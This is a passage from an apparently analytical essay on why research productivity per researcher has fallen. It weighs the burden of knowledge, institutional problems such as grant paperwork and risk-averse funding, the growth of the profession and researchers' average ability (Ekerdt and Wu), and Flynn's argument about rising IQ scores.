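Park and colleagues found something similar in their data. The average score fell sharply, but the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed nearly constant. Some of these may be records with missing references, but on any measure of landmark papers, the average can fall while their number stays the same. Suppose that 100 papers a year score 0.6 and 900 score zero, so the average is 0.06. If another 9,000 papers a year score zero, the average falls by 90%, to 0.006, although there are still 100 disruptive papers a year.

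The number of landmarks per researcher also falls if the yearly total stays at ten while the number of researchers grows from 10,000 to 100,000. The rate drops by 90%, from one per 1,000 researchers to one per 10,000. This does not imply that the typical researcher has become less able, or that the newcomers are less able than those already there.

Recognition is limited. There is one Nobel Prize in physics a year, however many physicists there are, and a list of the 50 most-cited papers always has 50 places. Even if every physicist became twice as capable, the number of prizes would not change.

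The number of discoveries that can be made at any given time may also be limited. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the structure of the same molecule, and the first to find it gets the credit. Adding 90 equally good laboratories may bring the discovery forward by a year or two, but there is still only one structure to find, so 99 laboratories will get no credit. And no number of able chemists could have sequenced a gene before anyone knew what genes were made of.

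## Accumulated knowledge and institutions as causes of lower output

Researchers have to learn what others already know before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that this learning gets harder as knowledge accumulates, so each generation starts research later or masters a narrower area. Other writers argue that universities, funders and companies have become worse at using researchers' time. Either way, output per researcher could fall while ability stayed the same or even rose.

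### How newcomers respond to more knowledge

In Jones's model, a young person who goes into research picks a field, such as aircraft or drugs, and decides how much of its underlying knowledge to learn. If learning all of it would take D years and one researcher learns a share b, training takes b × D years. Carrying out an idea requires all of the field's knowledge, so someone who knows only part of it needs colleagues who know the rest. The smallest possible team has 1/b members, rounded up.

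Suppose a field takes 10 years to learn and newcomers study for 5. Each knows half of it, so they work in pairs. If the field later takes 20 years to learn and newcomers study for 6, each knows 30% and a project needs four people. Training has become longer, expertise narrower and teams larger.

In the model, newcomers study longer because a growing population makes inventions more profitable, which justifies more preparation. Their expertise narrows if knowledge deepens faster than training lengthens. Researchers with narrower expertise have fewer ideas because they have less knowledge to combine.

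The burden of knowledge adds to β, the exponent in the idea production function that measures how quickly progress gets harder. If every 1% rise in technology narrowed researchers' expertise by 1%, and this cut each researcher's output by 1%, the burden would add 1 to β. Charles Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the American economy, so other causes, such as the exhaustion of easy discoveries, would have to account for the remaining 2.

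Ability also matters in this model, because someone who learns 20% faster can cover 20% more of a field in the same time. A rise in ability could therefore go unnoticed, because it would appear as slower growth in teams and specialisation.

### Inventors' ages, fields and teams

Jones looked for these patterns in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology categories. Inventors also became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields from one patent to the next. He measured this only for inventors working alone, because a team member can enter a new field by relying on colleagues.

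Patents do not give inventors' ages, so Jones matched names and postcodes to a website of public birth records and found a unique match for about a quarter of the inventors he looked up. Among people who first patented between 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

The age result is the weakest of the three because it is based on only 6,541 people over 15 years, and the trend disappears for age ranges that start at 35. Jones's data on individuals start in 1975, so the age limit helped him avoid mistaking experienced inventors for beginners, but it also leaves out many real beginners. Brandeis University's *The age of invention* reports that 22% of first-time patent filers in a later study were over 50.

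He then compared fields by depth, which he measured by counting the earlier patents each patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more of these predecessors had larger teams, and their solo inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement device patents. Yet in almost every field, the average age at first patent was about 29.

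In the model, people in deeper fields start no later than people in other fields. Fewer people enter fields that take long to learn, which reduces competition there until all fields offer equally good careers. Newcomers in every field then study for the same time and differ only in how narrowly they specialise. Jones designed the model to fit these facts, so they are not independent evidence for it. Degree programmes of similar length in every subject would also produce similar starting ages.

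Scientists have also specialised. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) studied 3 million scientists who published between 1900 and 2020. It measured how fast the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows with the number of papers they publish, using an exponent that does not depend on career length. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, has an exponent of 0.72, which corresponds to about 28 fields after 100 papers. A specialist physicist with an exponent of 0.23 would reach about three fields.

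The share of generalists among new scientists fell in all ten disciplines, most steeply in the natural sciences. Generalists were more likely than specialists to write papers with very high disruption scores. This fits Jones's assumption that breadth helps people have ideas, although the disruption index has the faults described earlier. But generalists published fewer papers a year, so employers who hire by counting papers would favour specialists even if knowledge had not deepened.

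In mathematics, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in these journals rose, as did the number of co-authors and the number of references in single-author papers. Stiffer competition for space in the journals could explain the later start but does not obviously explain the longer reference lists.

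### The ages of Nobel laureates

Nobel laureates provide a longer record. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) dates the prize-winning research of 525 laureates, and the table gives their average age when they did it.

| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

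The recent averages are uncertain by several years, because few discoveries made after 1985 had won a prize by 2008. Bjørk (2019), in *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, used the papers that the Nobel committees cite for recent prizes and found average ages of 42.0 for physics, 46.5 for chemistry and 45.1 for medicine. These are still higher than the averages for winners from 1901 to 1950, which were 35.4, 38.3 and 41.9.

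The rise has not been steady in every field. Akst reports in *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* that people who won the medicine prize between 1983 and 2015 had done their work at about the same age as those who won between 1950 and 1982. Credit may also have shifted towards the heads of large laboratories, who tend to be older, which would raise the average age even if young scientists contributed as much as before.

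In physics, the age at which laureates did their prizewinning work fell before it rose. Jones and Weinberg estimate that the share who did this work by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and fell to 19% by 2000. The peak came soon after quantum mechanics had replaced much of the older theory. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but he developed his version of quantum mechanics two years later.

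The burden-of-knowledge theory predicts a fall in age when a revolution makes old knowledge unnecessary, because newcomers then have less to learn. Consistent with this, physicists finished their doctorates younger, and highly cited physics papers drew on more recent work. Theoretical work also became more common, and theorists make their great discoveries about four years younger than experimenters do. But age fell and later rose among both theorists and experimenters, so the shift towards theory explains only part of the pattern.

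### What a later start costs

Some of the increase in age reflects an older population, since having more 50-year-olds leads to more discoveries by 50-year-olds. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) uses census data to adjust for this among American laureates and great inventors. Jones estimates that the age at which they began active research rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, and that they did not become more productive later in life to make up for the later start.

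If people work until 65 and produce the same amount every year, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens a career from 42 years to 34 and reduces lifetime output by 19%. If they produce twice as much per year before 40 as afterward, the loss rises to 27%, because lifetime output falls from 59 units (17 × 2 + 25) to 43 (9 × 2 + 25). Jones estimates a loss of about 30%.

Yearly output per researcher falls by the full 27% if everyone from age 23 counts as a researcher. If people still in training are excluded, output per active year falls by only 10%, from 59/42 to 43/34.

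Jones estimates that what each research worker adds to productivity fell by about 70% over the century, and writes that the 30% loss from a later start accounts for nearly half of that fall. This overstates the later start's share, because separate causes multiply. If a later start reduces output to 0.7 of its former level, the other causes must reduce it to 0.43 of that to reach 0.3, so their combined effect is considerably larger. His method also compares people of different ages at the same time, so it would miss any decline that affected all ages equally.

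To test whether training is necessary, Jones looked at laureates who were between their first and final degrees when a world war began. They finished their doctorates about two years later than others, so they seem to have made up the lost training. Those interrupted by World War II also made their great discoveries two to three years later, while World War I had little effect on the age of discovery. The delays show that war did not let people skip training, but a university that required a fixed number of years would have caused the same delay even if students did not need them all.

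### The opening of Soviet mathematics

Team size could change over time for many reasons, including cheaper travel, email, expensive equipment and changing rules about who counts as an author. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union to isolate the effect of knowledge. Soviet mathematicians, whom the government had kept largely cut off from foreign colleagues, were far ahead in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, but not in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis. After 1990 their work suddenly became available, so the amount that Western mathematicians had to learn rose much more in the subfields where the Soviets had been ahead.

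The researchers compared theoretical mathematics papers from the 20 years before and after the Soviet collapse, leaving out any with Soviet authors. The table shows the average number of authors per paper.

| Subfields | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Soviet contribution | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Weak Soviet contribution | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew about 8% more where the Soviet contribution was strong (1.33 ÷ 1.23 = 1.08), which matches the researchers' main statistical estimate. The gap began to widen only shortly after 1990. Mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised than those in other subfields. Email presumably reached both groups at the same time, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

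Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, however, and competed with those already in the West. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive and wrote fewer outstanding papers. This competition might have pushed people to collaborate. To test this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals local to Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians settled, and found the same growth in teams. A later version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect in countries outside the United States.

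This is the best evidence that additional knowledge makes teams larger. But teams also grew by 23% in subfields that received little knowledge from the Soviet Union, so the evidence does not show that knowledge caused most of the growth. Ordinary accumulation of knowledge may explain some of that 23%, but so may email and new authorship customs.

*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, used the same event to compare specialists with generalists. Generalists did better in slowly changing subfields, but specialists did better when change sped up. Specialising can therefore be a sensible response to rapid growth in knowledge, even if it reduces the range of ideas one person can combine.

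### Easier ways to learn

Knowledge also becomes easier to acquire. Schoolchildren learn calculus that only a few experts understood in the seventeenth century, and a biologist can run a statistical test without being able to derive it. Better instruments let a newcomer make measurements that once took years of practice. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) points to digital libraries, data-analysis software and video calls, and asks why progress has slowed despite them.

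Data on training and specialisation reflect the balance between these forces. Training time is b × D, so dividing it by breadth gives depth. Very roughly, if inventors train from 18 to 31, an extra 0.66 years per decade lengthens their training by 5%. If the 6% fall in field changes means an equal fall in breadth, depth rose by about 12% per decade (1.05 ÷ 0.94). The number of scientific papers grows by 3 to 4% a year, or at least a third per decade. The distance to the frontier would then be growing much more slowly than the literature, partly because teaching and tools have improved and partly because nobody needs to read most papers.

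Researchers nevertheless rely on increasingly old work. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) shows that the average age of references in American and British papers has risen steadily for a century. Digital search may have made old papers easier to find in recent decades, but it cannot explain the earlier part of the rise. The number of elderly American professors has grown since 1994, when universities lost the right to make them retire at 70 (Nintil, *Age and science*), but this growth also came too late to explain the earlier rise.

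### Time lost to applications and paperwork

Institutions could cause the same fall in output even if research has not become harder. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an essay on the Progress Forum, compares research to a car that needs more and more fuel to accelerate, because either the road has become steeper or the engine needs repair.

Paperwork is the most familiar complaint. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and federal agencies, has surveyed thousands of researchers with federal grants. The researchers estimated that administrative work took 42% of the time they spent on these projects in both 2005 and 2012, and 44% in 2018. Those figures cover reports and regulatory compliance as well as applications. Works in Progress says that, according to some studies, grant applications take up nearly half of scientists'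 time, but that is probably too high for applications alone.

The burden is therefore large, but it barely grew over those 13 years. The surveys rely on researchers' own estimates, and people who resent paperwork may exaggerate how long it takes. The surveys also do not go back far enough to show how much time scientists lost to it in the 1950s, when grants were a smaller part of academic life.

An Australian study by Danielle Herbert and colleagues found that researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal to the country's main medical research funder in 2012. About a fifth of the proposals succeeded, so each grant awarded took roughly 165 days of writing. Works in Progress explains that competition can waste this much effort because each applicant gains by writing a slightly better proposal than the others, but the number of grants stays the same. Together, applicants may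 put in work worth nearly as much as the grants.

### Funding that discourages risk

Grant systems may also steer scientists towards safe projects. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people rather than specific projects, supports them for several years, and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects for shorter periods and is less forgiving of failure when grants come up for renewal.

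One study compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards, and weighted the second group to resemble the first. After their appointment, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work.

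"Incentives and Creativity" interprets the extra failures as a sign that the scientists took more risks. But 39% more papers would produce about that many extra failures anyway, so the near-doubling of top papers is more informative. The institute also provides generous funding and prestige, and may have spotted promise that the weighting didn't account for, so flexible terms may not explain the whole difference.

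The study shows that funding conditions affect output, but it does not show that they have worsened. Even if all scientists had moved from Howard Hughes to NIH conditions, these estimates would imply a 28% fall in papers (1 − 1/1.39) and a 49% fall in top papers.

Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argue that scientists' incentives have worsened. In their model, a new idea needs many people to try it while it is still crude, but this early work attracts few citations. As citations became the main way to judge scientists over the past half-century, more scientists moved to established topics, where an audience already exists. The argument is plausible, but the model does not measure how much output science has lost.

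Established scientists can also keep newcomers out. Works in Progress cites research which found that after eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators published less, while outsiders entered the field and produced unusually influential work. This suggests that senior figures can hold back new approaches, but it does not show whether they do so more now than 50 years ago.

### The decline of corporate laboratories

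According to Works in Progress, corporate laboratories did much of the most important research in the middle of the twentieth century. The magazine attributes their decline to antitrust enforcement, the growth of universities and the difficulty of keeping ideas from competitors. It cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that companies capture only about 2% of the value of their innovations. It also reports that American companies increasingly cite one another's research, which suggests that more of the benefit now goes to rivals.

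Ashish Arora and colleagues report that research, as opposed to development, fell from about 30% of American companies' R&D spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. But Fort and colleagues' figures show that total R&D spending by patenting firms almost tripled over roughly four decades, so companies may spend at least as much on research as they used to.

Universities have also taken over some of the research that company laboratories used to do. They may do it less well, because a company can assign chemists, engineers and manufacturing staff to one problem, while academics need publications of their own. Measuring any loss would require comparing similar projects in both settings, which a count of closed laboratories doesn't do.

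### Telling the causes apart

The measured effects look small compared with the declines they are supposed to explain. On generous assumptions, later starts cut output by 30%, paperwork went from nothing to 44% of research time, and worse funding terms cut output by another 28%. Together these would leave 28% of the original output (0.7 × 0.56 × 0.72 = 0.28), about a 3.5-fold fall. Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold fall for the American economy, or 14-fold in absolute terms. The calculation leaves out the cost of narrower expertise, which nobody has measured well, and any fall in average ability as the profession expanded.

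Research productivity has also fallen outside academia. It fell 18-fold in semiconductors, where companies do not depend on academic grants, and it fell among German companies at about the same rate as in the American economy, although the two countries organise research differently. This pattern suggests that the decline is better explained by deeper knowledge and the loss of easy discoveries, which affect every country and every kind of employer, than by academic paperwork and citation counts, which can affect companies only indirectly, through the science they draw on.

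Those two causes should have different effects. If the burden of knowledge is lowering output, a sudden inflow of knowledge should enlarge teams, and a scientific revolution that makes old knowledge obsolete should let people make discoveries at a younger age. Evidence from Soviet mathematics and quantum physics supports these predictions, though each is a single case. If easy discoveries are running out, output should fall even among experienced researchers whose training, breadth and working time have not changed. The studies of inventors and laureates do not test this, because they measure changes in careers, not the difficulty of the problems.

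The institutional explanations would be easier to test by experiment. A funder could pay for staff to handle paperwork for some randomly chosen grant holders, and give others longer grants with no extra money. If paperwork is the main obstacle, the first group should produce more of the same kind of research. If fear of failure matters more, the second group should move into less familiar topics and have more failures per paper as well as more successes. If the closure of corporate laboratories lowered research productivity, it should have fallen fastest in industries whose companies closed them, after allowing for how mature each industry's technology already was.

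## Growth of the profession and the average ability of researchers

Rapid recruitment, unlike deeper knowledge or worse institutions, could lower researchers' average ability, because a profession that hires the ablest people first has to hire less able ones as it grows.

Suppose nine people could become researchers, and their abilities on some scale are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2. If only the top three do research, their average ability is 9. If the profession triples and all nine do research, the average falls by a third, to 6. This is a composition effect, since nobody has become less able. Total ability doubles, from 27 to 54, so the larger profession should still discover more.

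The effect depends on the share of people who do research, not the number. If the population doubled and a third of it still did research, there would be two people at every level of ability and the average would stay at 9. The effect also depends on the most able people entering first. If ability did not influence who chose research, the profession could triple without changing the average.

### Inferring ability from pay

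In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2026, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*), Ekerdt and Wu estimate the size of this effect in the United States, using pay to infer ability.

In their model, people differ in how much they would gain from college in any graduate job, and in how good they would be at research and at other graduate work. They go to college if the gain exceeds the cost, and then choose research if it offers them a better combination of pay and job satisfaction. Pay is a person's ability multiplied by the going rate per unit of ability. The going rate changes over time, but the distribution of ability in the population does not.

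The spread of pay can then indicate how much ability varies. If only the most able tenth of the population graduates from college, graduates have fairly similar ability and pay. When college expands, less able graduates join them, so the spread of pay widens. The spread did widen among both researchers and other graduates. Almost all of the widening occurred within occupations, and it was about as large among researchers under 35 as among all researchers, so neither a shift between occupations nor an ageing workforce explains it.

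People who change jobs provide a second clue. Someone who leaves research was presumably close to indifferent between research and other work, so leavers resemble marginal researchers, the people the profession would gain or lose if its size changed slightly. Ekerdt and Wu followed graduates in a national survey from 2010 to 2015. After adjusting for gender and race, they found that researchers who left had been earning 5.2% less than those who stayed. Other graduates who moved into research had been earning 13.4% more than those who did not. Marginal researchers therefore appear somewhat weaker than average ones.

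### An estimated halving since 1960

According to Ekerdt and Wu, researchers' share of the labour force nearly tripled, from about 0.8% in 1960 to 2.2% in 2021. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 52.6% over the same period. In their November 2024 draft, they estimated a fall of 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. Both estimates are equivalent to a fall of about 1.2% a year.

Nearly all of the fall in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of college. Graduates grew from about 10% of the labour force to 39%, so the average graduate became less exceptional. The share of graduates who do research fell from about 8% to 6%, which slightly offset the fall in ability.

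The draft also reports that the number of researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while total factor productivity grew at a roughly constant rate. Growth per researcher therefore fell about sixfold, or 3.1% a year. If average ability halved, that would account for a factor of two, and harder problems and other causes would have to explain the remaining threefold fall. Declining ability would explain much less of the fall in research productivity for computer chips. If chip engineers' ability fell by 1.2% a year from 1971 to 2014, that would have reduced research productivity 1.7-fold, but the measured fall was 18-fold.

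Ekerdt and Wu argue that Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment misses the fall in average ability, because average pay drops with it. In the example of nine people, suppose each point of ability earns $10,000. When the profession triples, spending rises from $270,000 to $540,000 and average pay falls from $90,000 to $60,000. Dividing spending by average pay gives three researchers at first and nine later, which is the headcount, although the supply of ability only doubled. A proper correction would need the price of a fixed amount of ability, which nobody can observe without already knowing how able researchers are.

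### Does pay measure research ability?

The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumption that the general ability that gets people into college has no influence on whether they then choose research. Under this assumption, a student who barely decided to attend is as likely to become a researcher as one of the most able in the class. If laboratories recruit mostly from the top of the class, adding weaker students would lower the average ability of graduates much more than that of researchers.

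However, researchers' pay spread out almost as much as other graduates' pay did. If laboratories had kept recruiting only the most able graduates, this should not have happened unless pay spread out for reasons unrelated to ability. Ekerdt and Wu attribute all of the widening to ability. But pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, and bonuses or differences between employers could have widened pay gaps in every group. According to the sensitivity figures in their appendix, if other causes produced a tenth of the widening, the estimated fall in ability would shrink by about 15%, to roughly 45%.

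Pay may also be a poor guide to research ability. Some scientists accept low salaries for the freedom to choose their own topics, and companies may pay researchers more for managing people than for having ideas. Those who leave research may simply have been in badly paid temporary posts. Ekerdt and Wu's pay data also exclude anyone who works 48 hours or more a week, which probably leaves out many of the most ambitious scientists.

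Researchers' pay has risen by at least a fifth relative to that of non-graduates in every gender and racial group in the study. If their ability also halved, employers must now pay about two and a half times as much, relative to non-graduate wages, for the same amount of ability. This is possible, since computers may have made skilled work more valuable. There is some support in a separate study of American wages by Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee, who estimated that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 30% higher if their average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. The corresponding figure in Ekerdt and Wu's draft is 32%. But both figures describe graduates in general, not just researchers.

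The model may also overstate how able researchers were in 1960. It assumes that everyone faces the same cost of college, so only ability determines who goes. But many able people in the early twentieth century could not afford college or never considered it. Among the earliest generations with test data, Americans who continued to college scored only about ten percentile points higher than those who stopped after high school. For people born in the 1940s, the gap was nearly thirty points. Many researchers working in 1960 belonged to the earlier generations, whose college students were less strongly selected for ability.

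### Women, immigrants and later generations

A profession can grow without lowering its standards if it starts to admit people it used to exclude. Suppose it consists of three men with abilities of 10, 8 and 6, and has turned away three women with the same abilities. If it then admits the women, it doubles in size and its members' average ability stays at 8.

Women's share of American researchers rose from about 9% in 1960 to 33% in 2021, and the foreign-born share rose from 13% in 1970 to 31%. But the share of white men in the labour force who were researchers also rose, from about 1.1% in 1960 to 2.9% in 2021, and white men had faced the fewest barriers. The opening of the profession can therefore have offset only part of the composition effect.

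To see how large the offset could be, Ekerdt and Wu assumed, as an extreme case, that all differences between groups reflect ability rather than barriers. With groups defined by gender and race, the estimated fall was 53.1%, almost the same as before. With groups defined by birthplace, it was 31.7% from 1970 to 2021, instead of 37.6%. The second result would require the average immigrant to be better at research than about 95% of American-born workers. Ekerdt and Wu consider this extremely implausible, so they treat the exercise as a bound at best.

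Later generations could also be more able than earlier ones, as the long rise in test scores might suggest. The model holds the distribution of ability fixed, so the 52.6% fall in researchers' average ability reflects only recruitment from further down that distribution. Ability at every rank would have had to roughly double (1 ÷ 0.474 = 2.1) to offset this fall completely. A smaller rise would have offset only part of it.

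### Test scores and patents

Denmark provides evidence that does not rely on pay. A policy change in 2002 led Danish universities to admit more PhD students. According to Ekerdt and Wu's draft, Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially as enrolment grew. This would be expected if the ablest applicants had already been getting places. But a sudden expansion may draw in weaker students than a gradual one would, because a gradual expansion gives schools and universities time to prepare more candidates.

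Akcigit and colleagues argue that research subsidies achieve less than standard models predict because some of the money goes to weaker recruits. Education subsidies can make research subsidies more effective.

Ekerdt and Wu compared the scores of two groups of young Americans on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, an aptitude test for military recruits. Government surveys began following one group in 1979 and the other in 1997. Among those who became scientists or engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the later group. Among everyone else, there was no such change. The comparison includes many engineers who do no research and covers only a small part of the period since 1960. Unlike the pay data, though, test scores cannot be affected by inflated salaries at the top.

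Patent data suggest the same trend but are weaker evidence. Ekerdt and Wu grouped American inventors by the decade of their first patent and adjusted for the year in which each patent was granted. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. But this adjustment compares inventors in the same year, when those who started later have less experience. If experience helps, each decade's newcomers will look worse than their predecessors even if they are equally able, and these differences accumulate over the decades. Ekerdt and Wu reduced this problem by limiting the comparison to the first ten years of each career, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate ability from experience.

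### Who leaves research

Experienced researchers also look better because many of the weaker ones have left. *Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles over three decades, found that the quality of a researcher's work declines steadily over the career. The decline is easy to miss because more able researchers keep publishing for longer.

Suppose five strong researchers begin by writing papers worth 10 points each and five weaker ones write papers worth 4, for an average of 7. Twenty years later, the weaker five have left and the others write papers worth 7. The average has not changed, although everyone who stayed has declined by 30%. The actual decline may be larger, since the average biomedical researcher's late-career articles receive one-half to two-thirds fewer citations than their early ones.

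Selective exit adds to the composition effect while a profession is growing. A fast-growing field has a high proportion of beginners, including many less able ones who will soon leave, so its average ability is lower than in a field of constant size that recruits equally able people. When growth slows, the proportion of beginners falls and average ability recovers.

Ageing also affects the kind of work scientists do. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. According to Nautilus, the study's main result is that scientists become better at connecting existing ideas as they get older but less likely to overturn them. An older profession could therefore produce less disruptive work even if its recruits were as able as ever.

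### Why a temporary fall affects β

Economists who ignore falling ability overestimate β, the exponent that describes how quickly progress gets harder. If λ is 1 and technology grows at a steady rate, then

β = (growth in researchers + growth in their average ability) ÷ growth in technology

The November 2024 draft uses growth of about 2.6% a year in the number of researchers and 1.5% in total factor productivity. β is 1.72 if researchers' average ability is constant, but 0.93 if it falls by 1.2% a year. Assuming constant ability therefore means counting the effect of weaker recruits as evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

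The distinction matters for long-run forecasts because the share of people doing research cannot rise forever. Once it levels off, the composition effect stops, but ideas keep getting harder to find. Crowding, which makes λ less than 1, also persists because it depends on the number of researchers rather than their share of the labour force.

If researchers are a constant share of the population, their number grows only as fast as the population, and the long-run growth rate is population growth divided by β. If the population grows by 1% a year, a β of 1.72 gives long-run growth of 0.58% a year and a β of 0.93 gives 1.08%, or 1.85 times as much. If two economies started equally rich and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would be twice as rich as the other after 138 years.

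The figure of 1.85 is uncertain because the same draft reports a sixfold rise in researchers between 1960 and 2017, which implies growth of 3.1% a year rather than 2.6%. The table shows how the result changes with the starting estimate of β. The last row applies the same correction to Charles Jones's estimate, which comes from different data.

| Starting estimate | β with constant ability | β with falling ability | Long-run growth multiplied by |
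|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers grow by 2.6% a year | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| Researchers grow by 3.1% a year | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Charles Jones's estimate | 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The correction lowers β by about 0.8 in each case (1.2 ÷ 1.5), which matters more when the uncorrected β is small. If average ability fell only half as fast as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, β would drop by 0.4, and even in the first row long-run growth would be only 1.3 times higher.

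Even the forecast of 1.08% a year is below the 1.5% assumed for past productivity growth in the calculation. Part of that past growth came from moving a larger share of the workforce into research, which lowered researchers' average ability but still increased total research.

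## Intelligence tests, chess and research output

Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that researchers' average ability halved assumes that ability in the general population stayed the same. But intelligence test scores rose for most of the twentieth century in nearly every country with data. This trend is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. If people had become that much better at solving unfamiliar problems, one might expect a surge of discoveries. Flynn looked for one, did not find it, and concluded that the tests do not measure what most people think they measure.

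### Flynn's argument from Dutch patents

An IQ score compares a person with a reference group. The test's publisher sets the group's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. Publishers periodically test a new reference group. In *Searching for Justice* (1999), Flynn recalls noticing that people who took two versions of the same test always scored higher on the older one. American children who averaged 100 on a version standardised in 1972 averaged 108 on the 1947–48 version. The only explanation he could see was that the later reference group was better at the test.

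Armies that tested almost every young man supplied cleaner data. Dutch conscripts took a form of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Their average score rose by 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

In a 1987 article, Flynn asked what should follow from a 20-point rise in Dutch scores if the test measures intelligence. On the 1952 scale, 0.04% of the Dutch scored above 150. After the rise, 2.27% should do so, more than 50 times as many. So many more exceptionally able people should have produced an unmistakable surge of discovery. Flynn searched newspapers and magazines and found no mention of one, and the rate at which patents were granted in the Netherlands had fallen to 60 to 65% of its 1960s level. He concluded that, across generations, the test measures something only weakly linked to intelligence, which can rise a long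 way while intelligence barely changes.

The percentages come from the normal curve. A score of 150 is 50 points, or 3.33 standard deviations, above an average of 100, and 0.043% of people score higher. When the average is 120, the same score is only two standard deviations above it, and 2.28% score higher. This assumes that everyone gained 20 points, including the most able. If low scorers gained more, the spread would shrink and fewer people would score above 150. The table shows how large this effect is.

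| Average | Standard deviation | Share above 150 | Compared with 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1952) | 15 | 0.04% | – |
| 120 | 15 | 2.3% | 53 times |
| 120 | 12 | 0.6% | 14 times |
| 120 | 9 | 0.04% | no change |

In the last row, a young man one standard deviation below average would score 111 instead of 85, while a score of 150 would not change. The average gain would still be 20 points.

Flynn also expected the surge too soon. The conscripts of 1982 were about 18 and had hardly begun to invent. Inventors working in 1980 were born roughly 15 years later than those working in 1965, so at the Dutch rate of gain they should have scored about 10 points higher, not 20. A uniform shift of 10 points makes the share above 150 grow ninefold, much less than 53-fold. Somebody should still have noticed an increase that large.

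### Why fewer Dutch patents need not mean fewer inventions

The Dutch patent counts also have problems specific to the Netherlands. Most patents granted there went to foreign companies, so the total is a poor measure of what Dutch inventors produced. In 1964 the Netherlands became the first country to let applicants postpone the examination of a patent for up to seven years. Applicants who lost interest before examination never got a patent, which reduced the number of grants but not the number of inventions.

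The European Patent Office, which began accepting applications in 1978, drew business away from the Dutch office because companies could now file one application covering several countries, including the Netherlands. But applications take years to become patents, so this can explain only the last part of the fall. It can also explain only the later part of the decline elsewhere in Europe, where Griliches reported that patents per scientist were already falling between 1965 and 1975.

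The fall in Dutch patents is therefore poor evidence that the Dutch became less inventive. But correcting the patent figures would not reveal a ninefold surge, so Flynn's puzzle remains.

By 1999 Flynn no longer relied on patents. He asked readers to imagine a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 who began work in 1952 and taught for 30 years. If the scores measure intelligence, she started out brighter than 75% of her senior pupils, was their equal by 1967, and by 1982 was less bright than 75% of them. Flynn doubted that any teacher had experienced this. He added that, by the standards of 1982, almost 40% of Dutch men in 1952 would have had an IQ below 75, a level at which some people struggle to follow the rules of their favourite sport.

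### What the rising scores measure

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from 271 samples covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. The average gain was 2.8 IQ points per decade. Scores on fluid tests, which require reasoning but little prior knowledge, rose by 4.1 points per decade. Scores on crystallised tests, which cover vocabulary and general knowledge, rose by 2.1.

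Flynn found a similar pattern within test batteries. Scores on the arithmetic, vocabulary and information subtests rose little or not at all, at least in English-speaking countries, but scores on a subtest that asks how two things are alike rose by perhaps 20 points per generation. He later suggested that people had learned to sort the world into abstract categories. If asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a modern child would say that both are mammals.

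This would also explain why science did not surge. Scientists in 1900 already classified animals and reasoned about hypothetical cases. If these habits mainly spread to everyone else during the twentieth century, more people gained the background for a research career, but the typical researcher did not become more able.

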